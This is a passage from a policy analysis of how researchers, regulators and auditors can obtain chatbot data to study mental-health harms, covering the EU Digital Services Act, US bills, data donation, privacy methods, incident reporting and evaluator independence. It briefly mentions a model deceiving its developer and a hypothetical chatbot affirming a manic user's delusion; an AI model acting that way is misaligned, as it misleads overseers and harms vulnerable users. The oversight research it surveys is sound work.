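Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that helps enforce the Act. The coordinator in the country where the company has its European base decides whether to approve an application. For ChatGPT, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. Researchers in other EU countries can apply through their own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first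 whether public data would be enough.

An application must show that the project would help people understand a "systemic risk" in the EU, or judge whether a company's measures against one are working. Here the term includes harm to public health and to minors, and serious harm to physical or mental well-being, so a study of whether ChatGPT's memory makes psychosis more likely to return would qualify. The term is much narrower in the AI Act, where it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. The researchers must also show that they need all the data they ask for, so they couldn't request every conversation in Germany to study a few thousand patients.

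The coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the company a formal request or tell the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay. The request states how the company must deliver the data. It may require the company to send the data to the researchers, or to let them analyse it in a secure environment without taking the records away. The company or a third party can run this environment. The company should not restrict which software the researchers use.

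A company can ask the coordinator to amend the request, for example because the data don't exist or because the company can't read them due to encryption. Commercial secrecy can justify stricter security, but it is not an automatic reason to refuse. The company can also ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline or cut short.

Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but these don't have to be complete, so researchers may not know which records they can ask for. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data", and that companies interpret it narrowly as aggregated, ready-made datasets. If a researcher asked for conversations, a company might offer weekly counts of flagged users instead, and the coordinator would have to decide whether that was enough. Article 40 also doesn't let researchers make a company run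 a trial or measure something new, and it doesn't fund the research.

### The first year of requests

The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, though some concerned AI features. The Commission held the roundtable to help launch the first requests to companies, which suggests few if any had gone out in almost seven months. An application filed on the first day should normally have received an answer by about the end of February 2026.

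Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which doesn't explain why. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is now using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results, threaten media diversity by drawing readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). This is the closest precedent for a study of ChatGPT, although counting clicks on news sites is much less sensitive than reading people's conversations about suicide.

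The route for public data is older, and companies' record on it is poor. In its first year, researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and unreliable data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. In July 2024 the Commission preliminarily found that X was failing to give researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and other breaches. In October 2025 it also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data. Companies will probably resist sharing private chats even more than they resist sharing public posts.

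### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that covers only ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* puts the deadline in January 2027.

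From then on, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service every year and take steps to reduce them. It must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, which Slaughter and May (2026) expect to be demanding for a product that changes so often. An independent auditor must check the company's work every year. Vetted researchers can apply for data. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $780 million based on 2025 figures.

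Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites two estimates of what one large platform spends a year on complying with the Act, $150 million and €260 million. The lower estimate comes from the research arm of an industry association. Both cover all of a platform's duties under the Act, and handling researchers' requests should be a small part of the total.

Companies publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but OpenAI's first reports may not appear until around spring 2028. This estimate assumes that OpenAI takes as long as the first companies that the Commission designated, in April 2023, which published theirs in November 2024. The reports may also be hard to use. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found this year's documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them.

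### Search or every conversation

The designation will be much more useful for research on harm if it covers all uses of ChatGPT, because people who confide in a chatbot are usually not asking it to search the web. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites a Politico report that the decision leaves conversations largely uncovered. Under this reading, the Act would apply when ChatGPT names the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when it discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that the chatbot's own risks, such as emotional dependency and addictive design, fall outside the strongest obligations.

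Past decisions offer some support for the narrow reading. In January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, its feature for broadcasting to large audiences, and expressly excluded private messages (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). OpenAI's user count also covers only search. Verfassungsblog's legal argument for designating ChatGPT, published six months before the decision, depended partly on treating its search function separately from its other features.

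On the other hand, the Act excludes private messaging between people, and a chatbot is not a person. The Commission's decision also refers simply to "ChatGPT", as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out. Vermeulen and Lemoine offer the best legal argument for a broad reading. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and the chat function could count as a related system. Vetted researchers can request data to study the same risks, so if that assessment has to cover ordinary conversations, researchers should be able to request them too.

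The narrow reading would also be hard to apply, because ChatGPT can search the web to answer one message and not the next. Suppose a man in crisis asks for a helpline, ChatGPT finds the number online, and the conversation continues for another hour without a search. A researcher who received only the exchange that used search would see a good reply but none of the conversation after it.

Experts could not settle the question in early September because the Commission had not published the full decision. The first application for ChatGPT's chat records may force an answer. A cautious applicant could ask for complete conversations that include at least one search, which would be easier to defend than a request for all conversations. That sample would leave out people who talk to ChatGPT only about their feelings, who may be at greater risk than people who also look things up.

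Even under the broad reading, researchers couldn't use Article 40 to compare ChatGPT with most of its rivals. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in this tier of the Act, and a companion chatbot with 5 million users in the EU would be too small to qualify.

### A bill and an inquiry in the United States

The *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Becca Balint, would have the Department of Health and Human Services award $3 million in grants to universities for research on how chatbots affect the mental health of people under 18. Any company that offers a chatbot to minors would have to give these universities the data they request if the data are necessary and relevant to the project. The Attorney General could fine a company up to $10 million for each project it obstructed and ask a court to order it to comply. The court order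 would matter more than the fine, since a large developer might willingly pay $10 million to keep damaging records private.

The money would have to last from 2027 to 2032 and, at $500 a person, would pay for only 6,000 participants in total. The bill sets aside more, $5 million, to teach parents and teachers about the risks. Scientists with other funding would get no right to data, so a university with a large federal grant for the same research could still be refused. A better bill would let a public authority approve projects regardless of who funds them, as Article 40 does.

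The company would also have to remove identifying information before sharing anything. This would help protect teenagers, but it would normally prevent researchers from matching a teenager's chats to their medical records or survey answers. Researchers could then study what chatbots write to teenagers but not how those teenagers fare. The company might also remove too much.

The bill would ban "addictive design features" for minors before the research is done. These include typing bubbles, avatars, memory of personal information from earlier conversations, and conversations longer than two hours. Researchers studying whether memory harms teenagers would mostly have to use records from before the ban. *Addictive Design Act*, from Rep. Balint's office, lists the American Psychiatric Association and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention among the bill's supporters.

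The published text, dated 16 July 2026, has blanks for the bill number and committee. Nothing suggests that either chamber has voted on the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, Balint or another member will have to introduce it again.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can already demand information from companies. Section 6(b) of its founding law lets it do so to study an industry, without first suspecting anyone of an offence. In September 2025 it used this power to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from keeping users engaged.

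The companies send their answers to the FTC, and outside researchers have no right to see them. A company that has never checked whether its heaviest users become ill can truthfully answer that it doesn't know. The FTC does not appear to have published a report from this inquiry yet. Its last comparable study, of social media and video services, began with orders in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

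### Chats donated by users

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes it possible for researchers to get data through users instead of directly from the developer. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. For ChatGPT, the copy includes their conversations, the time of each message and the model that answered, so researchers can see which version each person was using.

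*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right to build InVivoGPT, a collection of about 138,000 conversations from 300 people. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each got $5 for their conversations and could earn up to $7 more for a survey and other files, so the payments came to at most $3,600. About half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply, so they presumably relied on OpenAI offering the same download to everyone.

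The histories go back as far as December 2022, which lets researchers follow the same people for years. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion in at least one exchange during the month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. However, people who send more messages are more likely to have at least one such exchange. The average share of a participant's exchanges that were companion-like rose by less, from 5.7% to 9.1%. GPT-4o classified the exchanges, and its labels for these relationships matched the human reviewers' labels only 72% of the time.

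The participants were not typical users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Of the participants, 61% were men, only four were 65 or older, and none were under 18. The researchers acknowledge that they can't produce precise estimates for the population.

A more serious problem is that people may withhold the conversations that matter most. Suppose 1% of users have talked to ChatGPT about suicide, and they are one-fifth as likely as other users to donate their histories. They would make up about 0.2% of donors. A study of 300 donors would include an average of 0.6 of them, and more likely than not would include none. Paying more might attract more donors, but not necessarily these users. People can also delete a conversation before they request their data.

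Data donation may work better in a case-control study, which needs only a few hundred people but depends on knowing how they used a chatbot. If the patients and the comparison group donated their chat histories, researchers would have dated records instead of memories, and consent to link those records to medical notes. The results could still be biased if patients who blamed a chatbot were more willing to donate than patients who didn't.

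### Safe harbours and tiers of access

A safe harbour protects researchers who test a chatbot in good faith from account bans and lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for such protection in an open letter.

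In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed that Congress write the protection into law. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it. American researchers can face claims under laws against computer hacking and laws against bypassing copyright protection, so they would need exemptions from both. The new law would also have to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts.

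A safe harbour law would have let Kirgis and colleagues automate their tests on the ChatGPT website and run thousands of conversations instead of 28. But the users would still have been simulated, and the researchers would not have learned how many real users received similar replies. Klyman and colleagues therefore also want Congress to make AI companies share data with researchers.

Another kind of safe harbour protects companies that share data. A developer's lawyers would have less reason to object to sharing records if nobody could use them against the developer in court. But harmed users might then lose their best evidence. A fairer law could protect the developer from privacy claims over the sharing itself, while leaving it liable for any harm the records revealed.

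Strauss and colleagues model their proposed tiers of access on financial reporting. A listed company publishes standard accounts for everyone, opens its books to an auditor, and has to answer a regulator's questions. Under a similar system, an AI developer could publish every three months its number of users, hours of use and share of users in apparent crisis, broken down by age group and product version. Vetted researchers could study the underlying conversations in a secure environment, and regulators could demand any other information.

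The public tier would be cheap and would supply some of the missing denominators. It would also stop a company from choosing the figure that looked best, such as a share of messages instead of a share of users. But developers' figures would not be comparable until somebody set common definitions and checked that the companies followed them. Financial accounts are useful because accountants largely agree on what counts as revenue, and clinicians don't yet agree to that extent on what a good reply to a person in crisis looks like.

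### What "anonymized" chats reveal

Companies and researchers often remove names, addresses and similar details from chats before sharing them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much personal information this hides. They collected about 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their full histories. A language model classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. The typical user revealed some within the first 14% of their history.

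The researchers then used the model to remove messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion. They gave the same model the remaining messages from 1,057 users and asked it to guess each person's country, gender and age group. The table shows its F1 scores, which reflect both how often its guesses were right and how many of the people in each group it found. A perfect score is 1.

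| Guess | Language model | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

When the model guessed a person's country or gender correctly, it typically settled on that guess within the first 5% of their messages. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It guessed that 165 of the 360 women were men, often because they asked technical questions, and it did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A company that used such guesses to study how chatbots affect older women would study the wrong people.

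These results are a reason for caution, but they don't show that anyone can identify the person behind a chat. Millions of people can share the same gender, age group and country. Some guesses were easy, since a user who writes in Portuguese is probably the Brazilian in this group. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names before the test. If they didn't, the country would have been even easier to guess.

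The greater danger comes from combinations of details. A long chat history may mention a rare illness, a job and a court case in a small town, and a neighbour could recognise the writer from these alone. Removing all such details would protect the writer but also remove much of what a psychiatrist needs to know. Zaman and Garimella recommend that researchers work with chats in controlled environments, under agreements that forbid them from trying to identify anyone.

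A company can also protect people by keeping less data about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) treat collecting less personal data as one way to reduce systemic risks. If OpenAI deleted old chats sooner, fewer could leak, but researchers might be unable to study a patient's chats from before they fell ill.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

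A secure environment need not reduce accuracy, because researchers can analyse the exact records there. The main drawbacks are delay and expense, since staff have to check every table before it leaves and other scientists need separate approval to repeat the analysis. If the developer runs the environment, it may also see which questions the researchers ask, so a public body or university would be a better host. Such a host would also be better placed to hold hospital records alongside the chats.

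Releasing only totals, without individual records, is called aggregation, and it can hide why two groups differ. In the earlier example of 20,000 chatbot users, researchers who saw only the totals for heavy and light users could easily have blamed the chatbot for a gap that came from earlier depression. If a company released the detailed table but hid every number below 10, as data holders often do, the two figures for people without earlier depression, 5 and 9, would be missing. The company would have to hide some other figures too, because otherwise anyone could recover the 5 by subtracting 55 from the heavy users' total of 60.

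Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to published figures. The noise is large enough that nobody can learn much about whether any one person's data are included. In its standard form, a method *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*:

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The left side is the probability of getting such a result with one dataset, and the right side is the upper limit on that probability, based on the probability with the other dataset. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise. At ε = 0.1, including a person's data makes any result at most 1.11 times as likely. For a simple count of people, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε.

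Adding noise to data hinders research more when the harm is rare. An error of 14 people would barely change OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent. But the trial of 470,000 people described earlier would produce only about 47 cases among chatbot users and 24 in the comparison group. If researchers received only those two counts with noise added, they would be less likely to detect the doubled risk.

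| ε | Standard deviation of the noise in each count | Approximate chance of detecting the doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 19% |

The noise grows quickly when researchers want more than two numbers, because every published figure reveals a little more about the people in the data. Suppose a total ε of 0.5 has to cover 100 figures about the same people. Under the simplest accounting, each figure gets an ε of 0.005, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 280, far larger than the count of 47 cases. More sophisticated accounting reduces the noise but doesn't remove the problem.

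If one person can send 1,000 flagged messages, hiding that person in a count of messages takes 1,000 times as much noise as in a count of people. A company could reduce the noise by counting at most 10 messages from each user, but the count would then understate how much the heaviest users talk about a problem, and those users may be at the greatest risk.

Differential privacy therefore works well for figures that a company publishes about its whole user base, but poorly when the noisy data are all a researcher has on a rare harm. For rare harms, it would be better to let vetted researchers analyse exact records in a secure environment and add noise only to the few results they publish. Their main analysis would then lose no accuracy, and the journal could state how much noise each published figure contains.

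## Incident reporting and outside audits

Even researchers with exact records need to know what to look for, and the first sign of a new harm often comes from a patient, a relative or a doctor. Incident reporting gives these people somewhere to send what they have seen. In an outside audit, a person or body independent of the developer checks the developer's product or safety claims. Several governments have recently passed laws on incident reporting or outside audits, but most of these laws are about catastrophes and don't cover a chatbot that makes one person ill.

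### Following one report

The United States has no national system for reporting harm from AI. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose one in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, after comparing 11 existing systems. These include FAERS, the FDA's database of drug side effects, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the American aviation regulator.

Suppose such a reporting system existed, and a man with bipolar disorder talked to a chatbot every night for three weeks. The chatbot agreed that he had discovered a new source of energy, he stopped sleeping, and his sister took him to hospital. For the case to be reported, someone would have to suspect that the chatbot played a part. The sister may have seen the chats, but the psychiatrist may not think to ask about them. Gailmard and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem, because a reporting system collects only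 what people recognise as reportable.

The sister fills in a form with the product, the dates, what the chatbot wrote and what happened to her brother. Under the proposal, her report is voluntary, but developers would have to report a short list of severe events. FAERS works in a similar way, requiring reports from drug companies but not from doctors or patients. A central office would pass her report to the agency that knows the subject, such as the FDA for a medical device or the Federal Trade Commission for misleading advertising. Her brother's case fits neither well, because he was using a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had advertised as a treatment.

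A single report proves little, so analysts look for a pattern. With drugs, they often compare how large a share of each product's reports mentions a given problem:

Reporting ratio = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link this chatbot to mania, *b* is the number of other reports about it, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other chatbots. If 40 of 400 reports about the man's chatbot mention mania, compared with 40 of 1,600 about other chatbots, the ratio is 10% ÷ 2.5%, or 4. Drug-safety analysts commonly look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

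Regulators can do this calculation from reports alone, without knowing the number of users. But the ratio is easy to misread. If the developer fixed a fault that had caused half of the other complaints, the ratio would rise from 4 to about 7 with no additional cases of mania. If every chatbot caused mania equally often, the ratio would be about 1 and analysts would not notice the problem.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Investigators could ask the man for his chats, have the developer replay them, and check his hospital notes. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership called RADAR, in which academic researchers have investigated individual cases of harm from drugs since 1998. Its findings led to FDA warnings and changes in drug labels. For vaccines, American officials can also test a suspicion in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which can give rates because it uses the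 health records of people whose vaccinations are known. A chatbot version would need usage data linked to medical records.

The last step is to act, for example by changing the product, warning psychiatrists or ordering a post-market study. Gailmard and colleagues think that agencies already have many of the powers they need and that reports would show where Congress should add more. One gap is that no American agency can recall a companion chatbot.

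### Why most cases go unreported

Even in medicine, where reporting is decades old, people report only a small fraction of adverse drug reactions. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with a fuller count of cases. In the typical study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

Harm from chatbots could easily go unreported. A person in a manic state may feel that only the chatbot understands him, and his family may never see the conversations. If he recovers, he may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. The developer can search the chats for signs of harm, but it has a reason not to, because a record of harm may later help somebody sue it.

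The share of incidents that users report also differs between products, which makes comparisons unreliable even when the number of users is known. For example, if users of chatbot A have read about its dangers in the news and users of chatbot B haven't, A's users may report a larger share of incidents.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a harm | 60 | 30 |
| Users | 10 million | 5 million |
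| Reports per million users | 6 | 6 |
| Share of cases that anyone reports | 6% | 1% |
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Actual cases per million users | 100 | 600 |

A newspaper that had only the first row would call A twice as dangerous as B. After adjusting for usage, the two products look equally safe, though B harms its users six times as often. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage statistics as the first limitation of their proposal. Those statistics would allow the adjustment, but to detect B's higher rate of harm, somebody would also have to search a sample of users or patients for unreported cases.

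To address pilots' fear of punishment, the Aviation Safety Reporting System gives those who report a mistake a civil liability shield and immunity from licence suspension. NASA, which cannot suspend licences itself, collects the reports and publishes them without names. Gailmard and colleagues propose similar protection for AI companies that report promptly and openly, unless they have been wilfully negligent.

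That protection is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot, because the company sells the product and the man with bipolar disorder may have a good claim against it. A narrower rule could keep the developer's report out of court but still let him sue over the chats. The aviation model would suit a developer's employees better because, like pilots, they know about mistakes that their employer might prefer to keep quiet.

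Deciding how much to report is also difficult. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent, and a report on each would overwhelm any office that asked for them. Gailmard and colleagues propose starting with a few severe events and widening the list later. They concede that a short list could steer attention towards speculative dangers, and the first laws have mostly focused on such dangers.

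### Reporting duties now in law

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require developers to report serious incidents involving the most advanced models. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that the governor signed in October 2025, requires a yearly count.

| Law | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
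| EU AI Act, under the Code of Practice | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from July 2027 |

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is roughly the theft or loss of control of a model that results in injury, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The case of the man with bipolar disorder fits none of these categories. The public will see only an anonymised yearly summary of reported incidents.

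The EU rules are broader. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Code, the shortest deadline is two days, for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. The Code allows 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The man's case could therefore count, but only if the developer hears of it and thinks its model was probably involved, so a developer that doesn't look for such cases will have few to report. The Act has a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, but like the Act's monitoring rules, it mostly doesn't cover general advice and companionship.

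SB 243 is the only one of the three written to address everyday distress. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include ChatGPT. It exempts products used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Each year they must describe their procedures and report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data.

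Companies will report how many referral notices they send, though the law is often described as requiring reports on suicidal users. A company that reports a million notices may have sent one to each of a million people or 20 to each of 50,000. The count would double if the company got twice as good at spotting distress, and it would fall if the company's filter broke. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, so nobody could turn the count into a rate. Officials could still ask a company about a sudden change from one year to the next.

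The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill that any American state could adopt, would require companies to report more. Each company would publish the estimated number of users under 18 in each age group, the number of times its crisis procedure was activated, and what followed, including referrals. Readers could then calculate activations per 1,000 teenage users, but not how many teenagers were involved.

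### Voluntary databases and flaw reports

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit. It relies heavily on news stories, and Gailmard and colleagues note that it offers no formal legal protection to people who report. The Human Line Project, the support group whose cases Morrin and colleagues analysed, hears more directly from the people affected, but only from those who find it.

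In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a form for reporting faults that others can reproduce, whether or not they have hurt anyone. An incident report, by contrast, begins with a harm. On the flaw report, the researcher states which system was tested and when, how to trigger the fault, and which of the company's policies it breaks. For bad replies, the researcher should also state how often they occur, for example in 12 of 200 attempts with similar prompts. This gives the report a denominator, although it counts prompts rather than people.

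The form would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every company concerned. A fault in one model is often present in others, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI could leave Google's users exposed. The public would learn of the fault after a delay, to give companies time to fix it. Longpre and Appel also want developers to offer researchers a safe harbour, and to replace the bare email address many now offer with a proper reporting system. Security researchers have long worked in much this way.

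The method works much better for some chatbot faults than for others. Anyone can check within minutes whether an app still writes farewell notes. A delusion that grew over three weeks, in an account with memory, may be impossible to reproduce, and the company could close the report for that reason. The sister would do better to file an incident report and attach the chats.

### Who chooses the auditor

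Incident reports arrive only after something has visibly gone wrong. Auditors can look for problems earlier, but so far the developer has usually chosen the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes current assessments as mostly limited to public access, focused on models, and dependent on companies' goodwill. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has founded an institute that campaigns for outside audits (Fortune, 2026).

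The White House Accord lets companies choose their own auditors and gives them until 31 December 2026 to hire one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but her question is fair. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar weakness, since platforms hire and pay their own auditors.

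*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit ratings that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

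Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord by letting evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but has no veto. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

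Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The access may be comparable, but bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic invited METR and could decide not to renew the arrangement. An evaluator who finds something embarrassing will know this without being told.

Several American states have started to decide who counts as a qualified auditor. Their laws mostly refer to independent verification organisations, meaning expert bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws passed in 2026:

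- California's SB 813 lets such bodies apply for official status, but no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
- Connecticut will approve up to five bodies for a voluntary pilot scheme. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits.
- Illinois requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, and the audit covers catastrophic risks.

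Connecticut's reward encourages companies to volunteer for audits, but also to prefer easy ones. A company sued by a family over a suicide could defend itself with a certificate from a body that had tested an earlier version of the chatbot, or had never tested long conversations. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this danger by tying each finding to a named version, use and group of users, so that the finding lapses when the product changes materially.

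The SAFE KIDS Act, a bill from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require yearly independent child-safety audits of chatbot companies, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a summary from Curtis's office, does not specify who would choose the auditors or pay them. Unless the law settles this, companies will probably choose and pay their own auditors.

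Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a state agency would keep a list of at least five qualified evaluators and assign one to each company. The company would pay a fee into a state fund, which would pay the evaluator. No evaluator could assess the same company more than twice in a row. The reports would be public, and a chatbot that failed its evaluation could not be released.

The bill's requirement for a new evaluation after any substantive change to the model, filters or data practices would be hard to meet. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, which would have meant five evaluations. If each had counted as one of the evaluator's turns, the evaluator would have had to change after about five months. The state could instead require a full evaluation once a year and a short set of tests after each update.

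### What independence means in a contract

A company that lets in outside evaluators will want a contract, and its terms can undo much of what the company has publicly promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four subjects for such a contract: access, security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Some of the company's demands are reasonable, such as a ban on taking copies of a model off the premises, but others need limits. For example, readers have less reason to trust the result if the company controls the evaluator's notes.

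Transluce's tests of how chatbots handle mental health crises are a useful example because the terms are public. Transluce released a template of the agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also released a disclosure, following the December 2025 standard AEF-1, that describes the conditions of the work and how they may have affected the results. Because Transluce published the transcripts and more than a million scores from its automated judges as well, readers can both check the terms and rescore the same conversations.

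AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises four of them, and each would need a clause in the contract.

| Condition in AEF-1 | What a company could do without it |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can send the model any prompts it likes, and ideally study its internal workings | Supply a selection of good replies |
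| There is enough computing power to explore and repeat tests | Let the credits run out after the first round |
| There is enough time for a thorough assessment | Hand over the model three days before launch |
| The evaluator controls the scope, methods and presentation of results | Rewrite the main finding |

These conditions concern tests of a model, and an evaluator could meet all four without learning anything about real users. Transluce learned something about real users from the anonymized patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has published a dataset based on those patterns. But the companies kept the conversations, so they also decided how to look for the patterns.

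AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. So Transluce helped to write the standard, reported on its own work under it, and now assesses OpenAI from the inside. These overlapping roles are common in a young profession, and publishing the contract is more than most evaluators do. But they mean nobody outside the field has checked the standard.

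The forum's critics think the whole field is too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the forum members' links to AI companies and to a small circle of donors. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a board member of METR was a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are two of OpenAI's four assessors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Kalkar and colleagues argue more mildly that the few people who can do this work often share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and her colleagues themselves belong to organisations that evaluate AI, and they want the field to pay more attention to everyday harm.

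In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or are waiting for a job offer from it, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and evaluates the company with money from their father, who has invested in it. The rules may be a little stronger than this suggests, because Kalkar and colleagues say that anyone who holds direct shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should stand aside. That would probably cover the sister's shares, but not a pending job offer or the father's money.

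A waiting period before evaluators could join the company would address the problem of job offers. Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and disclosure would not remove it. The remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings, but it would still let the company choose them.

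### Real use or only the product

An auditor's independence helps little if the audit covers the wrong risks. An honest auditor assigned to catastrophic risk would have nothing to report about the man with bipolar disorder.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor looks at |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company's monitoring of its models, including released ones, but not what happens to users |
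| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Models and company practices; the access could extend to real use |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Illinois law | Not specified | Catastrophic risks |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Not specified | Child safety; could include real use |
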